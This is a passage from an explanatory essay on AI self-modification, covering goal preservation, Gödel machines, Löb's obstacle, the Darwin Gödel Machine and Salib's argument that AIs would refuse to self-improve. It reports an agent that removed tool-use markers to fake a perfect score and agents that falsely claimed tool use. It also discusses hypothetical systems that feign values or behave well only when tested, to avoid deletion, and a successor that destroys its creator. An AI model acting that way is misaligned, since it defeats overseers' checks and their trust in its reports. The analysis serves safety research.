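The model is also more pessimistic than it needs to be because it assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any step and that nobody corrects it. A real system might keep backups, modify itself rarely or have operators who restore an earlier version when its performance drops. It might also try to prove that a successor is sound before adopting it. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself, but note that it could make the same kind of mistake when reasoning about its fallibility.

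### When changing a goal serves the goal

Goal preservation has exceptions because an agent can sometimes achieve its current goals better by replacing them. The best-known exceptions involve other agents. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI system promises a person, Alice, a reward for being nice to it. Suppose the system values her being nice at 10 and giving the reward at −3. Once Alice has been nice, the system gains nothing by giving her the reward. If she foresees this, she won't be nice, and the system gets nothing.

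The system could solve the problem by giving itself a new final goal that makes breaking its word as bad as losing 5. It would then prefer paying 3 to breaking its promise. If Alice can see the change, she will be nice, and the system will end up with 7, as measured by its old goal, instead of nothing. A threat can work similarly. Omohundro suggests that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, because an opponent who knew about it might not attack.

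Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would account for most such cases. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. The last condition may be hard to meet. If a system's goals depend on billions of weights in a neural network, Alice can't confirm the change by reading the weights, and she may trust the new goals no more than she trusted the system's promise.

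An agent that often deals with the same people could instead build a reputation for honesty. However, Miller and colleagues argue that a reputation is less convincing if the agent can change its goals. The agent could break a valuable promise, then visibly adopt a goal of honesty to win over its next partner. Since it would lose less by ruining its reputation, others would have less reason to rely on that reputation.

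How much an agent would change its goals depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than any other to keep its goals, since it doesn't need anyone's trust. An agent with a few powerful rivals might adjust its goals somewhat. If many equally capable agents compete so fiercely that a small disadvantage is fatal, each might replace nearly all of its original goals with ones that help it deal with the others. A paperclip maker would then care very little about paperclips. This last scenario is speculative and depends heavily on the agents being able to see one another's goals.

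Bostrom adds that other people may prefer an agent to have certain goals. Developers might shut down a chess robot that cares only about winning but keep one that also values good sportsmanship. Adopting that value could then be the first robot's best way to win more games, though pretending to hold it might work just as well if the developers can't tell the difference.

Bostrom also describes an exception that depends on how an agent makes decisions. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. It might adopt a final goal of helping such agents, because this would be evidence that they had decided to help it too. He notes that the agent could get the same result without changing its final goals, by always acting as if it had the goal of helping them.

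Some exceptions don't involve anyone else. One arises because a complicated utility function takes up memory. Suppose the chess robot's function includes a long set of rules for valuing wins in a chess variant that it has a one in a thousand chance of playing. If the rules would make a difference of 500 wins in that case, they are worth half a win on average. If deleting them would free enough memory for three extra wins, the robot should delete them.

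An agent can discard part of its goal without risk. Miller and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the system proves the conjecture, it doesn't need a new goal, because the old one already covers the situation. But it could save memory by deleting the half that no longer applies.

An agent's goal can also be about its own goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion. If it doesn't have those values yet, it can achieve that goal only by changing what it wants.

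A large enough reward could have the same effect as any of these reasons. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, a companion to their paper on the delusion box, Orseau and Ring introduce the "Simpleton Gambit" to test whether agents would modify themselves in ways that harm them. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get more reward than any other action would bring, but only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximiser would accept. For example, the chess robot expects to win 5,000 games, so it should agree to become a machine that can only push one pawn if this somehow guaranteed it 20,000 wins. But if it was wrong about the offer, it would have given up the intelligence it needed to recover.

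### Goals that lose their meaning

All these exceptions assume that the agent can still use its old goal to judge which outcomes are better. Tegmark worries that this could stop being true as the agent's understanding of the world improves. He imagines an AI system whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and concludes that the souls its goal refers to don't exist.

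Goal preservation offers little protection against a change of goal when a system aims to get souls into heaven and then discovers that souls don't exist. Before the discovery, the system has reason to avoid any change that would lead to fewer souls in heaven. But if it changes its goal only when there are no souls, it loses nothing by its original standard. It would have reason to be very sure of its conclusion first, because even a one in a million chance that souls exist could determine its actions if nothing else matters under its goal.

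A partly undefined goal seems more likely than an empty one. Suppose a program's goal is to keep as many people alive as possible, and it learns how to copy a human mind into a computer. It then has to decide whether a copy counts as a living person. Both answers are consistent with the old goal in every case the program had met before, but they lead to very different futures. Bostrom mentions that an agent may re-express its goal in new terms when its basic picture of the world changes, but the old goal can't guide that translation in cases its meaning doesn't cover.

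Tegmark thinks that only goals defined by physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are certain to stay well defined as an AI system becomes more intelligent. He knows of no such goal that people would want a system to pursue. His worry applies mainly to systems with goals for the whole future of the universe. A robot's goal of winning chess games is less likely to become undefined, because the rules of chess determine what counts as a win, whatever physicists discover.

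Tegmark also worries that an agent might understand its goal perfectly and still reject it. People change their goals as they grow up and learn, and he sees hints that more intelligent people may be more inclined to do so. He compares the goal developers give an AI system to the goal evolution gave humans, which was to pass on their genes. People now understand that goal and routinely defeat it with contraceptives. An AI system that understood itself well enough might similarly defeat the goal its developers gave it.

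Growing up is weak evidence against goal preservation, since children don't choose it after judging the results by their present goals and couldn't prevent it if they wanted to. The comparison with evolution doesn't show an agent giving up its own goal either, because, as Tegmark himself says, people feel loyal to their emotional preferences and not to the genetic goal that shaped them. Someone who uses contraceptives is acting on those preferences and never had the goal of spreading genes. Similarly, an AI system could keep its goals through every self-modification without ever having had the goal its developers intended.

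## Checking a rewrite before adopting it

An agent that wants to keep its goals through a rewrite needs a way to tell whether the rewrite would preserve them. A chess robot would want a rewrite because its successor would find moves that the robot can't, so the robot can't list every move the successor would make and judge them one by one. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

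The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make against him. But as Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection*, they understood how it searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and be good at it. A self-improving agent needs similarly abstract grounds for trusting its successor.

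The usual model of a rational agent doesn't give the agent grounds for trusting a rewrite of itself. To calculate the rewrite's expected utility, the agent has to predict its consequences, including what its successor, the rewritten agent, would do. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents knew these consequences. Fallenstein and Soares think the best available model is an agent that uses formal proofs to reason about its successors, although they doubt that real agents would rely entirely on proofs.

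### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with a two-part program. One part works on the task and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that some rewrite of the program would be useful.

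The proofs start from axioms stored in the program itself. These describe how the hardware behaves, what the initial program is, what the designers know about the environment, how much each computation costs and what the machine's utility function is. The machine then improves itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each can write a candidate rewrite, called a *switchprog*, and build up a proof line by line.
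2. A proof technique can add a line only by stating an axiom, applying a valid rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's own state. An invalid step therefore can't get into the proof.
3. A checking instruction tests whether the last line is a "target theorem", which states that making the switch at some time $t_1$ has higher utility than not making it:

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

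4. If it is, and $t_1$ has not already passed, the machine runs the switchprog. This can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The theorem refers to a future time because checking a proof takes a while, and the machine's state changes in the meantime.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This follows from the right-hand side of the target theorem, which is the value of not switching. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so that value already includes any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose one rewrite would bring the chess robot 500 extra wins but delete its proof searcher, which would otherwise find, the next day, a rewrite worth 900 extra wins. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so a machine with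 true axioms can't prove it and keeps searching.

The guarantee is weaker than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests. It holds only relative to the machine's axioms, resources and initial search method, and the machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove is useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power might miss good rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That reply seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt changes that they have tested but can't prove are useful.

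The search is also far too slow. The first proof searcher divides its time among proof techniques by assigning each a probability, which is lower for longer techniques. If a technique is 20 instructions long and there are ten equally likely instructions, its probability is $10^{-20}$. Schmidhuber's bound then allows the search to take around $10^{20}$ times as long as running that technique alone. He calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof that the replacement was worthwhile.

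Some target theorems should be easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes negligible time to install. It is much harder to prove anything useful about changes to a system built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the effect of giving a coding agent more tools depends on how its model was trained and what task it has, even though more tools might seem certain to help. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove whether a new tool will help the agent or confuse it.

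### Löb's theorem

Another problem would remain even if searching for proofs took no time. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. When they formalised this idea in the most straightforward way, they ran into a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

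*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle with a simple kind of agent. The agent has a default action and a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose another action, but must supply a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who trusts the proof system can see that this agent will do at least as well as one that always takes the default.

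Now suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same design and a better suggester. The agent can't foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof. To conclude that those departures will be at least as good as the default, the agent has to infer "this is true" from "the successor has proved this".

Let $T$ be the formal system in which the agent reasons, $T'$ the one its successor uses, and $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ the statement that $\varphi$ is provable in $T'$. The agent then needs to be able to prove, for every relevant statement $\varphi$,

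$$\Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

It would be natural for the successor to go on using the same system, so that $T' = T$. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. It states that if a system can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable here, then $\varphi$ is true", it can already prove $\varphi$ itself:

$$\text{If } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

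The proof uses a sentence $S$ that is equivalent to "if $S$ is provable, then $\varphi$". If $T$ can prove $S$, it can also prove that $S$ is provable, and from these two facts it can prove $\varphi$. This reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T$ can show that if $S$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable too. With the assumption that $\varphi$ is true if it is provable, $T$ can then show that if $S$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true. This is what $S$ states, so $T$ has proved $S$. It can therefore prove that $S$ is provable, and $\varphi$ follows.

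This would be harmless if $\varphi$ were always true, but $\varphi$ can be any statement, including 0 = 1. A system that trusts all its own proofs can therefore prove every statement. In the example, the agent could prove that every action open to its successor, even the worst, is at least as good as the successor's default. It could also prove that a terrible rewrite was excellent.

An agent can avoid the contradiction by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does. If $T_0$ is a standard system, then $T_1$ is the same system with the added assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_1$ can trust a successor that uses $T_0$. $T_2$ adds the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. But each successor has to use a weaker system than the agent that built it. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that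 uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the latest version uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor by the same argument. It may be far better at finding proofs than the original agent was, but it can justify fewer changes to itself.

The 2014 paper argues that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that the axioms it shares with a proposed successor are consistent. Staying unchanged raises the same problem, because it amounts to a rewrite into an identical machine. If its axioms were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might "prove" that any action was acceptable and happen to take the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a proposed rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which readers may accept even though the machine can't prove it.

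Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises a more general version of this worry. If an agent has no formal grounds for trusting its own reasoning, it is unclear why it should value even its own continued existence.

### Ways round the obstacle

An agent given an extra rule that lets it trust successors that use its own proof system may put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. Every later version is in the same situation and reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

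An agent limited by the Löbian obstacle would press the button immediately, because it couldn't prove that its next version would press it. The obstacle therefore protects the agent from one kind of mistake, and a good solution would have to keep this protection while letting the agent approve sound rewrites.

A more promising approach limits which statements the agent trusts its successors to prove. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems in which an agent using one can trust the next, so rewrites can continue indefinitely. This trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every future time step, and a computer must be able to check the condition at any given step. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form, but "someone will eventually press the button" doesn't, because no amount of waiting could show that it was false.

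The restriction also limits the agent's goals. In the version Fallenstein and Soares describe, the agent adds up rewards over time, giving less weight to later ones, and its successors must be able to compute the reward at each step. Comparisons between plans can then take the required form. Fallenstein and Soares regard this as a partial solution and say a fully satisfying one remains an open problem.

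Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method in a working theorem prover. Their outer logic contains a model of an inner copy of itself and uses an added assumption about very large infinite sets to accept what the inner copy proves. The inner copy can't use the same assumption to accept proofs from a further copy. They extended the method so that it can apply more than once. They aimed to verify systems that replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing, while always satisfying a safety property that someone still has to state in formal logic.

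Another option is to leave part of the system unchanged. A commenter on the forum post *seeking collaborators*, which concerns research on tiling agents, suggests studying AI systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed at some level while what they learn becomes very powerful. The commenter thinks it might be easier to argue that such a system would end up with desirable properties. The drawback is that the system can't improve the fixed part, which might eventually limit it.

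Probabilities allow a less absolute kind of trust than proofs do, but standard probability theory doesn't help much here because it doesn't allow uncertainty about logic. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can be unsure about a digit until it has had time to calculate it.

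The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means that the algorithm will buy or sell shares for 50 cents. Suppose it kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for each successive digit. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sold one share on each digit could make an average of 40 cents a share indefinitely. To prevent this, the algorithm must set its prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

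Among the results that follow from this condition is a form of self-trust. In simplified form, for a statement $\varphi$ and a probability $p$,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the algorithm supposes that it will later give a conjecture a probability above 90 per cent, it should now give the conjecture at least about 90 per cent on that supposition. Skyrms required similar trust before an agent could count on more thinking to do no harm. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains that probabilistic beliefs avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. The algorithm expects its later beliefs to be more accurate but doesn't have to assume that they are always true.

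Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its good properties can take extremely long to appear. It also only forms beliefs, so it has no method for choosing actions or deciding what to think about. The self-trust result concerns the same algorithm after more thinking, so it gives a self-improving agent no grounds for trusting a successor that runs different code.

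Probabilities do not automatically prevent the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, had almost the same problem with the button as agents that rely on proofs.

### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement of proof. It lets a coding agent rewrite itself and then tests the result. Zhang and colleagues compare this to evolution, where mutations arise without any check in advance that they will help.

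The system begins with one agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, as do agents with fewer offspring, and no agent's chance is ever zero.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
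3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that helps little at first may make a better one possible later. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. The agents rewrote themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed the same.

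On SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing software, the system's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system added better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step in which it reviewed its own solutions. Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements never helped with later improvements. That version's weaker results are the best evidence that the full system benefited from improving the agent that makes the changes. The other version always built on the latest agent and kept no archive.

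Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at modifying itself, because modifying itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but the Self-Taught Optimizer's uneven progress suggests it isn't guaranteed. An agent could be excellent at writing a feature that someone describes to it but poor at thinking of features it needs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in its agents, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they hadn't. To detect this, the researchers had the code record markers whenever an agent actually used a tool, and a checking function looked for discrepancies. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The checking function could no longer detect the fault, which remained. Nothing suggests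 that the agent planned to deceive anyone. The search keeps whatever scores well, so it will keep a change that breaks the test as readily as a real improvement.

Ren and colleagues describe a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes the search by judging an agent by its "clade", a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50 per cent and its three descendants score 48, 51 and 50, while another scores 45 and its descendants score 52, 55 and 58. The second agent scored lower but was the better starting point. Judging agents by clade is closer to Schmidhuber's standard, which counts everything a rewrite leads to, but the system estimates that value from results instead of proving it.

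In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the modification procedure itself can also be changed, and reports that this has brought gains across different kinds of task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) instead has agents share experience with one another. Making more of the system editable removes a possible limit on its progress but also gives the search more ways to spoil a test, so it becomes more important to keep the scoring out of the agents' reach.

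### What a test can establish

When many candidates are tested and the best is kept, its score tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose a search produced 80 agents that could each solve only a fifth of a large set of tasks. If every agent tried ten random tasks, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one would solve five or more. That agent would seem to be a large improvement when it was no better than the rest. With 200 tasks each, the chance that any agent would solve half of them would be negligible. Zhang and colleagues guard against this error by starting with ten tasks and then giving the more promising agents more of them.

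Testing an agent on more tasks of the same kind doesn't show that it will do well on different ones. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine analyze their own results on the benchmark, so they could in principle adapt to its peculiarities. Zhang and colleagues also note that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many language models. They report that the features the system discovered also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which is better evidence of a general improvement than a higher score on the original benchmark.

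Rare faults are hard to find by testing. If a fault has probability $q$ of appearing in any one game, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ test games is $(1-q)^n$. Suppose the chess robot's successor plays 1,000 games without a problem. This is good evidence against any fault that appears in more than about three games in a thousand, since a fault that common would go undetected only 5 per cent of the time. But the successor will play 10,000 games, and a fault at that rate would appear in about 30 of them.

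If a single failure would ruin the robot for good, it needs to be much more careful. It would need about 284,000 clean test games, 28 times as many as it ever expects to play, to rule out by the same 5 per cent standard any fault with at least a one-in-ten chance of appearing during those 10,000 games. This may be feasible for chess, since software can run many copies at once, but much less so for an agent whose tasks each take a week. The calculation also assumes that the test games, including the opponents, are like the real ones.

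Goals are harder to test than skill, because agents with different goals can behave in the same way. Suppose the robot thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a rewrite would leave it caring about making pretty patterns instead of winning. Each test changes the odds according to how likely each kind of successor is to pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{changed} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unchanged} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{unchanged})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{changed})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unchanged})}$$

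If an unchanged successor always passes and a changed one has an even chance of passing each test, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that the successor has changed from one in ten to about one in 9,000. But if a changed successor would also pass every time, the chance is still one in ten after a million tests. A changed successor might always pass because the tests include only positions in which the prettiest move is also the best, or because it recognises that it is being tested and wins to avoid deletion. The robot could fix the first problem by choosing better positions. The second is much harder to fix, and it gets worse as successors become better at telling tests from real games.

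A proof can cover situations that no test has included, but it is only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, a successor could fail in a way that the proof seemed to rule out. Fallenstein and Soares allow for this in their model by including a chance that the successor will stop working as a program that receives an observation and acts on it. A proof also shows only that a rewrite serves the utility function as written. If the developers forgot to exclude wins by cheating, a Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite is an improvement because it makes the machine better at cheating.

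An agent can use both proof and testing on one rewrite. For example, the chess robot could prove that a new search routine always chooses the same moves as the old one, then run it to see whether it is faster. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in some property of a future version's code. Proof works for properties that someone can state exactly, such as two routines giving the same output. If a successor's behaviour depends on billions of retrained weights, nobody yet knows how to write "it still has the same goal" as a statement about those weights, so the agent would have to rely mainly on tests.

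## The argument that an AI would refuse to improve itself

An agent that can't tell whether a successor would share its goals can choose not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason to make that choice. He circulated the argument as a working paper in 2023, and the full version appeared in the online publication Lawfare the following year.

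Salib takes the standard case for fearing advanced AI as given. Its premises are that a capable system can have almost any goal, that instrumental convergence holds, and that it is hard to give such a system the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). These premises apply whether the maker is a person or an AI, so if people have a reason to fear a more capable AI, a less capable AI has the same reason. Salib uses "fear" as a metaphor and claims only that a goal-directed system would act as if it were afraid.

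He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more capable system to collect the world's steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the hardware the paperclip AI runs on. When the paperclip AI tries to disable it, the steel collector destroys its creator, because it couldn't collect steel if it were switched off.

### Why copying the training objective doesn't help

The obvious precaution is for the AI to give its successor the same goal. This seems easier for an AI than for a person, whose goals are vague and hard to write down. Developers train an AI with an objective function, which is code that scores its behaviour, and the AI could copy that code.

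However, if the copied function counts only the paperclips each system makes itself, the successor will compete with the original for metal and win. If the original cared about the score, it could avoid this by having one running copy of the function score both systems together.

Salib thinks that training a successor with the same objective function probably wouldn't preserve the original AI's goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns to value something that accompanied reward during training instead of what its developers meant to reward, like the agent that came to value keys instead of open chests. Suppose the paperclip AI earned its rewards by bending metal into shape, and so came to value bending. It trains a successor with the same objective function. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, earns high scores for it and comes to value casting. The successor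 is an improvement by the objective function because it makes more paperclips, but it is a disaster for the original's goal because it will use metal for casting that the original could have bent.

The original AI can't copy its love of bending directly either. Unlike the objective function, which is readable code stored in one place, the learned goal is spread across billions of weights, and the AI can't identify it there any more easily than its developers can. People who want to align an AI with human goals face the same problem.

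Salib gives three reasons to expect misgeneralisation by default. Many different goals would earn reward in any given training environment, so a system is likely to come across one of the wrong ones first. Concrete goals such as bending are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Developers also discard systems that visibly pursue the score itself. These are good reasons to think a system's goals will differ from its objective function, but weaker evidence that its goals will differ from its successor's as much as bending differs from casting, especially if the successor starts from the original's weights and already values bending.

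The AI has to weigh the risk that an upgrade would change its goal against the gain if it didn't. Suppose the AI would bend 1,000 paperclips without an upgrade. An upgraded version that kept its goal would bend 3,000, and one that preferred casting would bend none. The upgrade is then worthwhile if the chance of keeping the goal is above one in three. If an upgraded version that kept its goal would bend ten times as many, a chance of just over one in ten would be enough. When the gains are large, Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if goal changes are very likely, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

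### The order in which three abilities arrive

Salib thinks that whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. It has no reason to refuse if it can't see the risk or if it can align its successor. The abilities can arrive in six orders if no two arrive at once.

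| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people, on Salib's first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it is able to improve itself | Low |
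| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it is able | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it is able | High |

The AI actually refuses an improvement that it could make in only two of these cases, the ones in the first and third rows. If $t$ stands for the time at which each ability arrives, the refusal lasts for

$$t_{\text{align}} - \max(t_{\text{improve}},\ t_{\text{see}})$$

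and there is no refusal if this is zero or less. For example, an AI that sees the risk in year 1, becomes able to improve itself in year 3 and learns to align a successor in year 8 would refuse for five years. If it saw the risk only in year 6, it would improve itself for three years and then refuse for two.

Salib's ratings also look odd under the formula. He rates "see the risk, align, improve" as low in danger and "align, see the risk, improve" as high, yet the AI would behave the same way in both cases. It can already align a successor by the time it can build one, so it never has reason to refuse.

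In every row, "align" means aligning a successor with the AI's goals, which may not be what people want. It is therefore dangerous for an AI to stop refusing to improve itself unless people have already found a way to align it with their own goals.

### Whether an AI would see the risk first

Salib considers "see the risk, improve, align" by far the most likely order, because he expects AI systems to solve easier problems before harder ones and thinks each ability requires the one before it. To see the risk, a system must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do frontier machine-learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because most ways of building a capable system would produce an unaligned one. An AI looking for a safe way to improve itself would probably find many unsafe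 ways first.

He also points out that nearly everyone can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, while only a few people can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote, the language model GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but it didn't seem very good at machine-learning research.

The weakest part of this ranking is the claim that self-improvement requires a system to understand its own goals. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both found useful improvements without any sign that either considered whether its successors would share its goals. Salib answers that such narrow tools may be very dangerous but fall outside his argument, which concerns systems that improve themselves to achieve their goals. This answer is consistent, but it means that AI systems could become far more capable without any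 system ever facing the choice he describes.

Being able to explain a risk also doesn't show that an AI would act on it. GPT-4 could repeat an argument that appears many times in its training data. To refuse an upgrade for Salib's reasons, the bending AI must work out that it values bending and not paperclips in general, consider that a successor might prefer casting, and judge this likely enough to outweigh the gain from the upgrade. If it mistakenly believed it valued paperclips in general, it would think copying the objective function was perfectly safe.

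Human behavior also counts against the argument. Salib stresses that people understand the danger of building more capable AI, and they are building it anyway. He blames an arms race, in which each company or country expects its competitors to continue if it stops. Some developers may also think the danger is small or the reward is worth the risk. An AI could go ahead for the same reasons.

Salib considers what would follow if his ranking were wrong. If AI systems usually learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than advancing AI. People can already advance AI, so he would expect them to solve alignment soon. If systems usually learned to align successors before they could even see the risk, alignment would have to come about without anyone working on it. This could happen if, for example, any sufficiently intelligent system came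 to accept the same moral truths. In both cases the world would be safer than the table suggests.

The inference about people assumes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people. If some AI systems have goals that are much easier to pass on than human goals, they could learn to align their successors while people were still far from a solution.

### The predicted plateau

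Salib predicts from this ranking that AI progress will level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." He defines human ability as performing every cognitive task about as well as an average person. A system at that level would understand the danger of a more capable successor but would find alignment roughly as hard as people do, so it would want to wait. That would give people a chance to solve alignment first, though Salib warns that they could waste it by building superhuman systems themselves.

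Progress hasn't levelled off since 2024. Newer Claude models have continued to score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Claude Mythos Preview's result in Anthropic's training-code test suggests that GPT-4's weakness at research no longer describes the best systems. These results don't refute the prediction, because people decided to build each model and the models had no part in the decision. They are closer to the outcome Salib warned about. A model might also beat researchers at one task without matching an average person at every task, in which case AI hasn't yet reached the point where he expects a plateau.

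The prediction is hard to test because it applies only if AIs have their way. If AI progress continues, defenders of the prediction can say that people are in charge. A better test would be whether systems that help build their successors try to avoid the work. Claude has written much of Anthropic's code, which counts a little against the idea that capable systems already act on this fear. This evidence would be stronger if Claude clearly had long-term goals that a successor might threaten.

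So far, events seem to have followed roughly the order Salib expected. Models could describe the risk before they were very useful in research, and they became useful in research while alignment was still unsolved.

A plateau might also be short. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which developers run 10,000 simulations of their best researchers at ten times human speed, which would provide 100,000 years of research every year. The essay is about trustworthy systems working on alignment for people, but a system trying to align a successor with itself would benefit just as much from the extra researchers. Salib excludes this case in a footnote, arguing that running millions of human-level systems and letting them coordinate freely amounts to building a superintelligence. The exclusion is large, since human-level software would be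 easy to copy.

The essay also points out that the systems could begin by aligning a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which is much like the problem people have now. Small steps are easier to check, but the risk accumulates. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance of preserving it through fifty steps would be about 60 per cent.

### Gans's economic model

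Salib credits one earlier academic paper with formally asking whether an AI would want to improve itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) reached a similar conclusion using an economic model. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, issued it as a working paper in 2018 and published it in *AI & Society* in 2026.

Gans uses a "jungle economy", in which nobody needs to trade because stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have. People have strengths from 0 to 1, and $f(s)$ is the amount of resources held at strength $s$. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength. It can raise its strength to $y$ at a cost of $c(y)$ and then take everything held by anyone weaker, so it chooses $y$ to get as much as possible of

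$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over the range of strengths, and reaching strength $y$ uses $30y^2$ units. Each small increase in strength gains the AI more resources than it uses, so the AI raises its strength to the maximum of 1, takes all 100 units, and has 70 left for paperclips. This is the outcome people worry about with such systems.

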